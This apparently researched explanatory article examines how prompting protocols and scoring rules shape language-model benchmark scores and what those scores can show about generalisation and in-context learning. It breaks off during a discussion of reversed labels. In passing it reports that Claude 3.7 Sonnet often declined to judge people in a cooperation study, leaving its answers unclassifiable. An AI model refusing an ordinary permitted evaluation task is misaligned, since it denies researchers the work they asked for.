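# Zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought and majority-vote prompting as ways of testing language models

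## How a model's text becomes a classification decision

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece is given the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Classification means assigning each item a label from a fixed set, such as spam and not spam, or positive, negative and neutral. Researchers used to build a classifier by training a program on thousands of labelled items for that one task. Since around 2020, they have often skipped this step and instead given a general-purpose language model a written question, called the prompt.

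In zero-shot prompting, the evaluator gives the model only an instruction. Few-shot prompting adds some solved examples. In chain-of-thought prompting, the evaluator asks for written reasoning before the answer, and in majority voting, the evaluator collects several answers and keeps the most frequent one. Papers report an accuracy for each method, and readers, and quite often authors, take these accuracies as measurements of how well the model generalises, adapts or reasons, or of how stable its judgements are.

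A model's measured accuracy depends on the test protocol, which consists of the wording of the prompt, the examples, the settings for generating text, the number of runs, the rule for reading the answer and the rule for scoring it. Suppose a moderator wants every message in a chat labelled "threat" or "not a threat", and one message is "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending". The right label is "not a threat", but a model could understandably get it wrong because the message mentions killing someone and attaches a condition.

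### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Language models work in tokens, units of text that are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a formula turns the raw scores into probabilities. Xiao and Zhu's textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026) has it in this form, where $u_i$ is the raw score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature:

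$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that after the spoiler message only two tokens are possible, "not" with a raw score of 2 and "threat" with a raw score of 1. The probability of "not" is 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. So at a temperature of 1, about 27 in 100 runs, each a complete answer to one prompt, would open with "threat", even though the model and the message stay the same.

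At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle this gives the same text every time, but in practice some systems still vary. Many evaluators also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, keeping either the $k$ most likely tokens or the smallest set whose combined probability reaches some threshold. These choices are all part of the decoding settings.

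### Two ways to read off a label

A scoring program needs a label, but the model produces prose. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a complaint about slow restaurant service, to which a model replies "The polarity of the text can be classified as negative". The answer is correct, but the program still has to extract the word "negative" from it. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) argue that scoring prose is hard because one idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two wordings mean the same thing are the models being tested. Evaluators usually avoid this problem by restricting answers to a closed list that a simple program can check.

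One method is to let the model write and then run a parser, a rule or program that finds the label in the text. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about changing states, uses a typical parser. It searches for the phrase "Final Answer:" followed by a permitted value and, if the phrase is missing, takes the last permitted value that stands on its own. The parser in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) searches backwards from the end of the output so that it finds the final answer rather than an earlier guess in the reasoning.

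Parsing can fail even with only two labels. The word "threat" occurs inside "not a threat", so a parser that searches only for "threat" would mark the spoiler message as a threat whichever label the model chose. A similar problem arose in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), where the labels were "good" and "bad" and Llama 2 13B often added long explanations containing both words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers often could not be classified because the model followed ethical guidelines and declined to judge the person in question.

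The other method, option scoring, doesn't require the model to write an answer. The evaluator appends each permitted label to the prompt, checks how probable the model rates it as a continuation, and chooses the most probable label. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) scored multiple-choice tasks this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3.

Choosing the label with the highest probability avoids parsing the model's text, but if the labels differ in length, the evaluator has to decide how to compare their probabilities. For example, a model might give "threat" a probability of 0.30. For "not a threat", it might give "not" 0.5, then "a" 0.6, then "threat" 0.9, which multiply to 0.27. The decision is "threat" if the evaluator compares 0.30 with 0.27, but "not a threat" if the evaluator compares the geometric mean per token, which is 0.30 for the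 shorter label and 0.65 for the longer one. Brown and colleagues used per-token likelihoods for most tasks. On three datasets, they instead divided each option's probability by its probability after a neutral cue such as "Answer:", which corrects for options that are likely whatever the question.

The layout of the options also affects the score. Biderman and colleagues tested the same models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two common prompt styles. In one, the model scores the text of each answer. In the other, the prompt lists the answers with letters and the model scores the letters. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% with answer texts to 72.4% with letters, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would yield with four options.

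Letters solve the length problem because each is a single token, so a tester can look only at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this fails. The reply may open with some other word, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a permitted letter that means something else, as in "A possible answer could be C". *Look at the Text* (2024) compared first-token scores with scores based on the written answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. Llama2-7b-Chat scored 34.9% and 43.1%, and Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 showed almost no difference.

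These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the gaps may not hold for current ones. The comparison is impossible for many current models because their providers do not release the probabilities, and evaluators have to parse written answers instead. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of fables and their morals, could obtain probabilities from GPT-4o for the 20 most likely tokens, but not from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models in the study.

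### The four protocols on one message

Here is a zero-shot prompt for the spoiler message. It holds an instruction and the item, and no solved examples.

```
Decide whether the message is a threat. A threat expresses
a serious intention to harm someone.
Reply with one line only, either "Label: threat"
or "Label: not a threat".
```

Message: I'll kill you if you spoil the ending
```

A two-shot prompt puts two demonstrations, meaning solved examples, between the instruction and the item:

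```
Decide whether the message is a threat. A threat expresses
a serious intention to harm someone.
Reply with one line only, either "Label: threat"
or "Label: not a threat".
```

Message: I know where you park. On Friday you will pay for this.
Label: threat

Message: My mother will murder me when she sees this haircut
Label: not a threat

Message: I'll kill you if you spoil the ending
```

A prompt with $k$ demonstrations is called $k$-shot. Brown and colleagues, who established this terminology, typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change, so any effect the demonstrations have on its answers comes from the prompt text alone. This effect is called in-context learning. The demonstrations must come from outside the test set, because otherwise the evaluator would be giving the model answers to test questions.

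A chain-of-thought prompt changes the instruction about the reply:

```
Decide whether the message is a threat. A threat expresses
a serious intention to harm someone.
Think step by step about what the writer means. Then finish
with one line, either "Label: threat" or "Label: not a threat".
```

Message: I'll kill you if you spoil the ending
```

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes a passage of reasoning and then the label. Since each new token depends on all the text before it, the label depends on the reasoning as well as on the message. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a direct answer as going from the text $x$ straight to the label $y$, and a chain of thought as going from $x$ through a written trace $z$ to $y$.

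For a majority vote the evaluator sends a prompt several times at a temperature above zero. Five invented runs of the chain-of-thought prompt might come out like this:

| Run | The model's text, shortened | Label after parsing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People say this about films all the time. Label: not a threat | not a threat |
| 2 | The writer names a killing and a condition for it. Label: threat | threat |
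| 3 | This is exaggeration between friends. Label: not a threat | not a threat |
| 4 | Without context this could be a joke or a threat. | unreadable |
| 5 | The supposed trigger is trivial, so the tone is playful. Label: not a threat | not a threat |

"Not a threat" wins with three of the five. An evaluator who had sent the prompt once, and happened to get run 2, would have recorded an error. With a fallback like the one in *PetriBench*, the parser would take the last label in run 4 and read it as "threat", and the vote would be three to two. In symbols, with $K$ runs and $y^{(k)}$ for the label from run $k$, the decision is

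$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left(y^{(k)} = y\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The winner needs only more votes than any other label, so with three or more labels it may have less than half. A vote over the final answers of several sampled chains of thought also goes by the name self-consistency.

### Why these are not four values of one setting

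Zero-shot and few-shot prompting differ in how many demonstrations the prompt contains. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write reasoning before its answer, and majority voting combines several runs into one decision. These three choices are independent, so even two options for each give eight possible protocols, although tables of results tend to list the methods as if they were alternatives.

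Studies often combine these methods. Guo and colleagues tested direct answers, chains of thought and votes over chains, all without demonstrations, so every protocol was zero-shot. *BT-APE* (2026), a study of how to classify software requirements, presents its baselines in order of increasing sophistication. The last combines few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting by including a reasoning trace in every demonstration. For its vote, *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) pooled answers to slightly different wordings of the prompt instead of repeating one wording.

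Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, lists a protocol called "Maj@32 5-shot CoT", in which the prompt held five demonstrations, the model wrote out its reasoning, and a majority vote over 32 runs gave the decision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67.2% with this protocol on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 59.4% on the same questions with a zero-shot chain of thought. These figures don't show how much of the 7.8-percentage-point gain came from the demonstrations and how much from the vote, because both changed at once. The same table allows a cleaner comparison on MMLU, where five-shot prompting gave 88.7% without a chain of thought and 90.4% with one, and the written reasoning was the only named setting that changed.

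Reasoning models complicate the second question because they are trained to write out reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Xiao and Zhu describe the usual training method, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the ones that reach a correct result. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early reasoning models. Given the zero-shot prompt above, such a model may reason at length before it produces its single line. The argument-classification study tested models from Llama through DeepSeek to GPT-5.2, but used an explicit chain-of-thought prompt only for the Llama models because all the others had a built-in reasoning mode. A reader who sees "zero-shot" in a table therefore knows how the model was prompted, but can't tell whether it answered directly.

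### From decisions to a score

Accuracy is the share of items that a model labels correctly. It is easy to understand but can badly mislead when one label is rare. If 5 in 100 messages are threats, a program that always outputs "not a threat" is 95% accurate but useless to a moderator, because it misses every threat.

Macro-averaged F1, or macro-F1, is the common remedy. For each label, precision is the share of items given that label that belong to it, and recall is the share of items belonging to it that were given the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low when either is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a frequent one. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), another study of requirements classification, reports macro-F1 for this reason.

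Suppose a slightly better program correctly flags one message as a threat but misses the other four. Its accuracy is 96%. For "threat", precision is 1 and recall is 0.2, so F1 is 0.33; for "not a threat", F1 is 0.98. Macro-F1, the average of these two F1 scores, is 0.66, which is a much fairer measure of the program's performance than accuracy. A second formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision and recall over the labels first and then takes the harmonic mean, which gives 0.74 here. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) showed that the second formula gives inflated scores to heavily biased classifiers and can change which of two classifiers ranks higher, and recommended the first formula.

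Evaluators disagree about how to score answers that the parser could not read. *PetriBench* counts them as wrong. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* leaves them out of the accuracy. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Science Instruction?* (2026) allows one retry with a reminder of the format, then leaves them out and reports them separately. *ScopeBench* (2026), on cultural norms, keeps them in the total but does not count them as errors of any type. If a model gives 80 right answers, 10 wrong and 10 unreadable, its accuracy is 80% when unreadable answers count as wrong and 89% when they are left out. Under the *ScopeBench* rule its error rate is 10%, which could be misread as an accuracy of 90%.

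Leaving out the unreadable answers also skews the evaluation toward easy messages if the model rambles mostly on the hard ones.

The share of answers that a parser cannot read varies widely between models and benchmarks. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching parser could not read 97.6% of the ARC-Challenge answers from the smallest EuroLLM model, with 1.7 billion parameters, but could read those from the 9-billion version. For the 3-billion Llama-3 model, the parser failed on 8.1% of answers on ARC-Challenge and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In *ScopeBench*, 17 of 21 models never produced an unreadable answer. The problem may well be negligible for a capable model and a short list of labels, but readers can only know that if the evaluator reports the failure rate.

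### The score and the ability

A score records how many of a particular set of messages a model labeled correctly with a given prompt, settings and parser. A claim about the model's ability is meant to extend to messages nobody tested and prompts nobody wrote. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses a term from psychological testing, construct validity, for the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing it is meant to measure. In its review of 445 language-model benchmarks, 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis, objects that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

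Descriptions of prompting protocols often already treat the score as a measure of ability. *AGIEval* (2023), a benchmark built from human exams, describes its zero-shot setting as a test of "innate ability to reason" and its few-shot setting as a test of how quickly models adapt and learn from limited examples. At least one teaching text, *Natural Language Processing* (2026), explicitly warns students not to credit a model with successful reasoning just because its written explanation sounds plausible.

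Four inferences of this kind are in common use:

- Generalisation: if a model labels items correctly from an instruction alone, it can carry what it learned in training over to a new task.
- Adaptation: if demonstrations in the prompt raise its accuracy, it has learned the task from them.
- Reasoning: if writing out a chain of thought raises its accuracy, it reached its answers by reasoning.
- Stability: if repeated runs mostly give the same label, its judgement of the item is stable.

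## Zero-shot prompting: does the score show generalisation?

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues called zero-shot prompting the most challenging setting, and sometimes an unfair one, because even a person asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what to put in it. But they thought one-shot or sometimes zero-shot prompting gave the fairest comparison with human performance, since people often start a new task from an instruction alone.

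Someone who sorts messages correctly after reading one sentence of instructions has applied general knowledge to a new job. Whether the same is true of a model depends on how many examples of the task it saw in training, but Brown and colleagues' definition of zero-shot only counts examples in the prompt. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) call an evaluation zero-shot only if the model has never seen an example of the task. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learned tasks from the prompt or recognised them from training. The possibilities they described ranged from recognising training examples just like the test items, to recognising the same task in another format, to learning an entirely new skill. They thought that translation must come from training and that tasks with nonsense words were more likely to be new.

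To get from a good zero-shot score to generalisation, one has to assume three things:

1. The model had no training on the task.
2. The prompt tells the model what the task is.
3. The label that the evaluator records is the model's decision.

### Has the model met the task before?

Language models train on web text, which contains some of the test items. Brown and colleagues tried to remove these overlaps from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in and retraining was too expensive. They then flagged every test item that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data and scored the model on the remaining items. They flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed when the flagged items were excluded. Many of the overlaps were harmless. In three reading-comprehension sets, over 90% of the items were flagged, but in every case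 they checked, the training data contained only the passage, not the questions and answers.

This check finds copies of test items, but a model may also have seen other examples of the same task, such as thousands of labelled film reviews that aren't in the test set. Li and Flanigan call this task contamination and looked for it by comparing dates. They ran 12 models, released between 2020 and March 2023, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 pairings, the dataset came out before the model's training data was collected, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. They compared the models' scores with a majority-class guess, which gives every item the dataset's most common label.

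Models beat the majority guess significantly more often on the older datasets, with and without demonstrations. Li and Flanigan also asked each model to produce training examples for each task, and treated success as a sign of contamination. That left 51 pairings of a model with a newer dataset that showed no such sign. The model beat the majority guess by a statistically significant margin in only one of them, which paired an early GPT-3 variant with a news-sentiment dataset.

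Because newer datasets may simply be harder, Li and Flanigan dropped tasks known to be difficult for language models. They also found no relation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of models fine-tuned for it. The choice of models is a bigger problem. Going by the dates in the study, 28 of the 51 pairings involve four models whose training data ended in 2020 or earlier. The open models also scored about the same as always guessing the most common answer, even on old datasets, where contamination could have helped them. So the figure of 1 in 51 partly reflects how weak the models were.

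Their search of actual training data also gave mixed results. Alpaca is Meta's LLaMA with extra training on instructions, and the extra data included eight examples of a film-review sentiment task. Alpaca outperformed LLaMA by 14.6% on this task, but by 24.2% on another task for which the search found no examples.

These models are now several generations old, and zero-shot classification has improved a lot. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) tested eleven open models on five datasets. The best, Gemma 4 31B, averaged about 80%. Always guessing the same label would do very badly on two of the datasets, which have 77 and 151 labels, so it is no longer true that models rarely beat guessing. But the datasets date from between 1995 and 2020, and Cook and Song say they cannot be sure that the models did not train on them. It is therefore unclear how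 much of the models' performance comes from having seen the data before.

Olmo 3's training data are public, so researchers can search them for test items. *Soft contamination* is training text that has the same content as a test item in different words, which a search for shared strings will usually miss. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search of the model's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the rest. The search found at least one reworded duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions.

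The researchers then measured how duplicates affect a score. They chose MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about short stories, because they had found no duplicates of it in the training data. They trained a small Olmo 3 model on rewritten versions of half the questions. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to about 86%, and accuracy on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form, rose just as much. But on True Detective, a related benchmark, accuracy stayed between 28% and 30%.

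A gain on unseen questions usually counts as generalisation, but the researchers call this one shallow because it did not extend even to a similar benchmark. The pattern was not universal. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, while rewritten logic puzzles hardly helped. None of these is an ordinary text-classification dataset, so the size of the effect on sentiment or topic labels is unknown. But a model could plausibly score well on new items from an old dataset and much worse on messages from another source.

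### Practising the task without seeing the test

Most models that the public uses have also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions with good answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flaw or Artifact?* that two well-known collections of these tasks include question answering, summarisation and classification, each in many phrasings. Many influential collections also draw on the training portions of benchmarks, according to Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A zero-shot sentiment prompt may therefore give such a model a familiar kind of task, even if the test items are new.

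Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to separate this kind of practice from memorised test items. They took 56 models without instruction tuning as a separate stage, and compared those trained before November 2023 with later ones, from around the time when developers began to describe mixing instruction data into ordinary training. Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the comparison has to allow for that. They fitted

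$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation spent on training, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat chance, and $r$ is chance accuracy. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

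They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared on both benchmarks, mostly because the older models improved so much.

A second experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models led mainly because they had memorised test questions. On ARC-Challenge and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they had no significant lead when the evaluators scored the text of each answer, but a large lead when the evaluators listed the same answers with letters, as MMLU does. Their lead on MMLU disappeared without the lettered list. A model that had memorised the answers should do well in both layouts, so the lead more likely came from skill at lettered multiple choice.

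The prompts for all these benchmarks included 5 to 25 demonstrations, so none of the scores is zero-shot. I still expect the point to hold for zero-shot prompts, because an instruction alone helps a model that hasn't been trained on the task even less than demonstrations do.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this practice as cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise recommend giving every model equal practice before a comparison. This is a sensible way to rank models, but the scores still don't show generalisation, because the task is not new to a model that has just trained on 100,000 multiple-choice questions.

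### Does the prompt convey the task?

If a score reflected a grasp of the task, trivial changes to the prompt's layout should not change it. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting details such as capitalisation, spacing, the punctuation after a field name, and the numbering of options. They tested ten layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap in score between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

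Prompt layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in another layout about 14% of the time. Most of these prompts included one or five demonstrations, which help show the model the expected format. A zero-shot prompt has none, so there is little reason to think it would be less sensitive to layout.

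Hua and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. They scored the open models' multiple-choice answers both by option scoring and by having a second language model, given the correct answer, judge whether each written reply matched it. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with option scoring and 0.5 with the judge. The ranking of the four open models was also more consistent with the judge, with an average correlation between templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30. On a mathematics benchmark, a carefully built parser gave results about as steady as the judge's.

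This is good evidence that average accuracy depends less on wording than the older work suggested, at least for models of this generation, but weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. Over all six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates, and whether the model got the others right depended on the wording. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, only 52% got the same verdict under every template.

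*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) shows how such changes can cancel out. The researchers gave GPT-4o the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond zero-shot, 100 times each, opening with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". Switching from one opening to the other raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 points on another. Over the whole set, the difference was too small to detect.

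In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis covering four models, Sadrieh (2026) found that an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example, meaning that a phrasing helped on some examples and hurt on others. The share was over 70% on two tasks, judging whether a statement follows from a text and judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

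For the moderator with the chat messages, two wordings of the instruction could both reach 90% accuracy and still flag different people. Voting over reworded prompts can reduce this variation, but it is a different protocol.

*BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot text classification, uses the same label descriptions for every model, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive", without tuning them to any model or dataset. This prevents anyone from picking a prompt because it raises a particular model's score. But Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt layout's success with one model only weakly predicts its success with another, so even a fixed prompt may favour some models by luck. They recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible layouts.

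### Is the recorded label the model's decision?

Besides being affected by label length, option scoring ignores replies outside the permitted labels. If the labels for the spoiler message are "threat" and "harmless", a model that treats the message as a joke may give most of its probability to "joke", "exaggeration" or "banter". That leaves little for "harmless", so "threat" can score higher even though the model's most likely replies all imply that the message is harmless.

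Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this problem. Their example is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" as the only sensible option. A language model also gives probability to "bathtub", a commoner word for much the same thing, and this lowers the score of the listed answer. Their correction resembles the division by a neutral cue that Brown and colleagues used on three datasets, but with a cue suited to the task:

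$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{P(y_i \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x$ is the full prompt with the item and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is the cue. If "threat" has a probability of 0.20 with the message and 0.10 without it, its ratio is 2. If "harmless" has a probability of 0.05 with the message and 0.01 without it, its ratio is 5, so "harmless" ranks first despite its lower probability.

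On SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, the correction raised the zero-shot score of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters from 63.6% to 71.4%, and that of the version with 6.7 billion from 54.5% to 80.0%. The larger model therefore went from nine points ahead to almost nine points behind. When scores were averaged over 15 other prompts, the larger model led both with and without the correction, which suggests that the reversal depended heavily on one particular prompt. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the correction often did no better than raw probabilities.

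Later work shows that the scoring rule can still matter a lot. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports zero-shot results for Llama 3.1 8B on eight classification datasets. The same model's macro-F1 averaged 30.6% with raw label probabilities, 24.9% with the usual adjustment for length, and 46.7% with the paper's own correction. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have badly underrated the model.

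Cook and Song's results are more reassuring. Excluding the two smallest Llama models, they found an average accuracy of 72.4% when the models wrote their labels freely and 72.3% when the evaluators scored the full labels. Replacing the labels with letters lowered accuracy by about five points. Their prompts listed the permitted labels, which probably helps because it makes a model less likely to spread its probability over synonyms. With a recent instruction-tuned model and a prompt like this, the recorded label usually reflects the model's answer fairly well. Scores from older studies, or from prompts that don't list the labels, warrant more caution.

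### What would support the stronger reading

Whether a zero-shot score shows generalisation may matter little in practice. Chatbot users type an instruction, rarely supply examples, and don't care whether the model practised the task in training. A zero-shot score measures how the model behaves in that situation. Cook and Song note that zero-shot classification is especially useful where labelled data are scarce or the labels change often. An organisation in that position mainly needs to know how many items the model will get right.

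This is a good defence of zero-shot testing if the test resembles the use. A moderator who labels 300 messages from the actual chat and runs the intended prompt on them learns something useful, wherever the model's skill comes from. A score on a public dataset is a less reliable guide. Training on rewritten MuSR questions raised the Olmo model's MuSR score by 20 points, but a user with puzzles like those in True Detective would have seen no improvement.

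Showing that a model can apply its knowledge to a new task takes different evidence. A recent dataset helps, but the model may still have been trained on it. Li and Flanigan suspected that one of their newer datasets had reached OpenAI before its release, because its creators had tried it out on GPT-3 models. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends benchmarks whose items keep changing, and a second benchmark on a related skill as a control. If a model improves on the first benchmark but not on the control, the improvement is probably shallow.

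Invented tasks are a stronger test of generalisation. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use them in sentences. Its sentences were plausible, and one used a past tense of the verb "screeg". But they tested only a handful of words, and the prompt included earlier examples of the exercise, so this was not a zero-shot test.

A zero-shot classification test could use an invented rule, such as labelling a message "blue" if it states a condition and "green" if it does not. "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" is blue, and "I know where you park. On Friday you will pay for this" is green. Only the second is a threat, so practice at spotting threats would not help the model apply the rule. The evaluator should write the rule and the messages privately, swap the two colours in half of the runs in case the model favours one word, and try several wordings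 of the instruction.

High accuracy on many such rules would be much stronger evidence of generalisation than the same accuracy on film reviews. The model would still use familiar skills, since it has seen conditional sentences before, but so would a person given the same instruction.

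## Few-shot prompting: does the gain show learning from the examples?

Suppose a model labels 70% of the chat messages correctly from an instruction alone and 84% after an evaluator adds 16 demonstrations. A natural reading of the 14-percentage-point gain is that it measures how much the model learned about the task from the examples. On this reading, the demonstrations caused the gain because nothing else changed, and the model must have learned from them which messages count as threats because that is what they show.

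The first half is fine as long as nothing else in the protocol changed. The second half doesn't follow, because demonstrations contain more than the rule that links messages to labels. The two examples used earlier, the parking message labelled "threat" and the haircut message labelled "not a threat", also show which labels are permitted, how to format the answer and what sort of text to expect. They make it clear that the task is threat detection, which may have come up many times in the model's training. Swapping the two labels would break the rule but leave everything else in place, so an experimenter can measure how much the rule contributes by changing the labels.

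### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six models prompts with 16 demonstrations and replaced each correct label with a random one from the permitted set. The models ranged from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The researchers used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six. They scored every model both by direct scoring, which picks the label that is most probable given the text, and by channel scoring, which picks the label that makes the text most probable.

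Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, depending on the model, and by 2.6 points on average in classification, but most of the gain from few-shot prompting remained.

Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tested. With direct scoring, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. When they left out either the texts or the labels, scores were about the same as with no demonstrations, or lower.

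They distinguish a strict sense of learning from a broad one. In the strict sense, a model learns a task if it picks up from the examples which inputs go with which labels, and their models did not learn new tasks this way. The broad sense also counts adjusting to the labels, the format and the kind of text, which the models did. A few-shot gain supports the claim that a model learned in the broad sense, but a reader could easily take the claim in the strict sense.

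### Why another group found the opposite

In the same year, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenged this result. It reports experiments that made a growing share of the labels wrong and fitted a straight line to the scores:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Here $y$ is accuracy and $s$ is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels, so the slope $\beta_1$ measures how sensitive the model is to wrong labels. The slope averaged about 0.31 over 17 datasets and reached 0.815 on one hate-speech dataset. Random labels are wrong half the time on a task with two labels, so the average slope implies a loss of about 15 percentage points of accuracy.

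The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Min and colleagues reported macro-F1 for classification and averaged over datasets, which hides large differences between datasets. They acknowledge that random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset. The later experiments used accuracy and relied mainly on direct scoring, which was more sensitive to wrong labels than channel scoring. The slope was also close to zero on tasks that the models could barely do. Wrong labels do little harm when a model is already guessing, so including such tasks in an average makes labels look unimportant.

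Part of the effect on hate speech has another cause. If most messages in a dataset are harmless, reversing the labels marks most of the examples "hate", and a model may output that word more often just because it is common in the prompt. When the experimenters balanced the labels on several datasets where one label was much more common, the slope fell but still averaged 0.19 for one model and 0.31 for the other.

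### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two abilities that a few-shot score mixes together. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the demonstrations and applying what training taught about it. Task learning means picking up a new link between inputs and labels from the pairs themselves. If a model only recognises tasks, then

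$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

where $x$ is the test item and the $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the demonstrated texts and labels. In other words, the answer depends on which texts and labels are in the prompt but not on how they are paired.

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and meaningless labels on 16 classification datasets. The meaningless labels were digits, letters or symbols, which they reassigned for each test item, and they removed every description of the task from these prompts. A model can't do well in this condition by recognising the task alone, because only the example pairs show what each label means.

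With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points. With meaningless labels, small models did badly, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 or more demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with meaningless labels as with real ones. LLaMA-65B also improved but did not match its accuracy with real labels. Accuracy rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

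This partly explains the result of Min and colleagues. Most of their experiments used 16 demonstrations and models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, and under those conditions recognition accounts for most of the score.

### Reversed labels

A harsher test uses demonstrations whose labels contradict the meaning of the words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled every positive film review "negative" and every negative one "positive", and swapped the labels in five other two-label tasks. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score below 50%.

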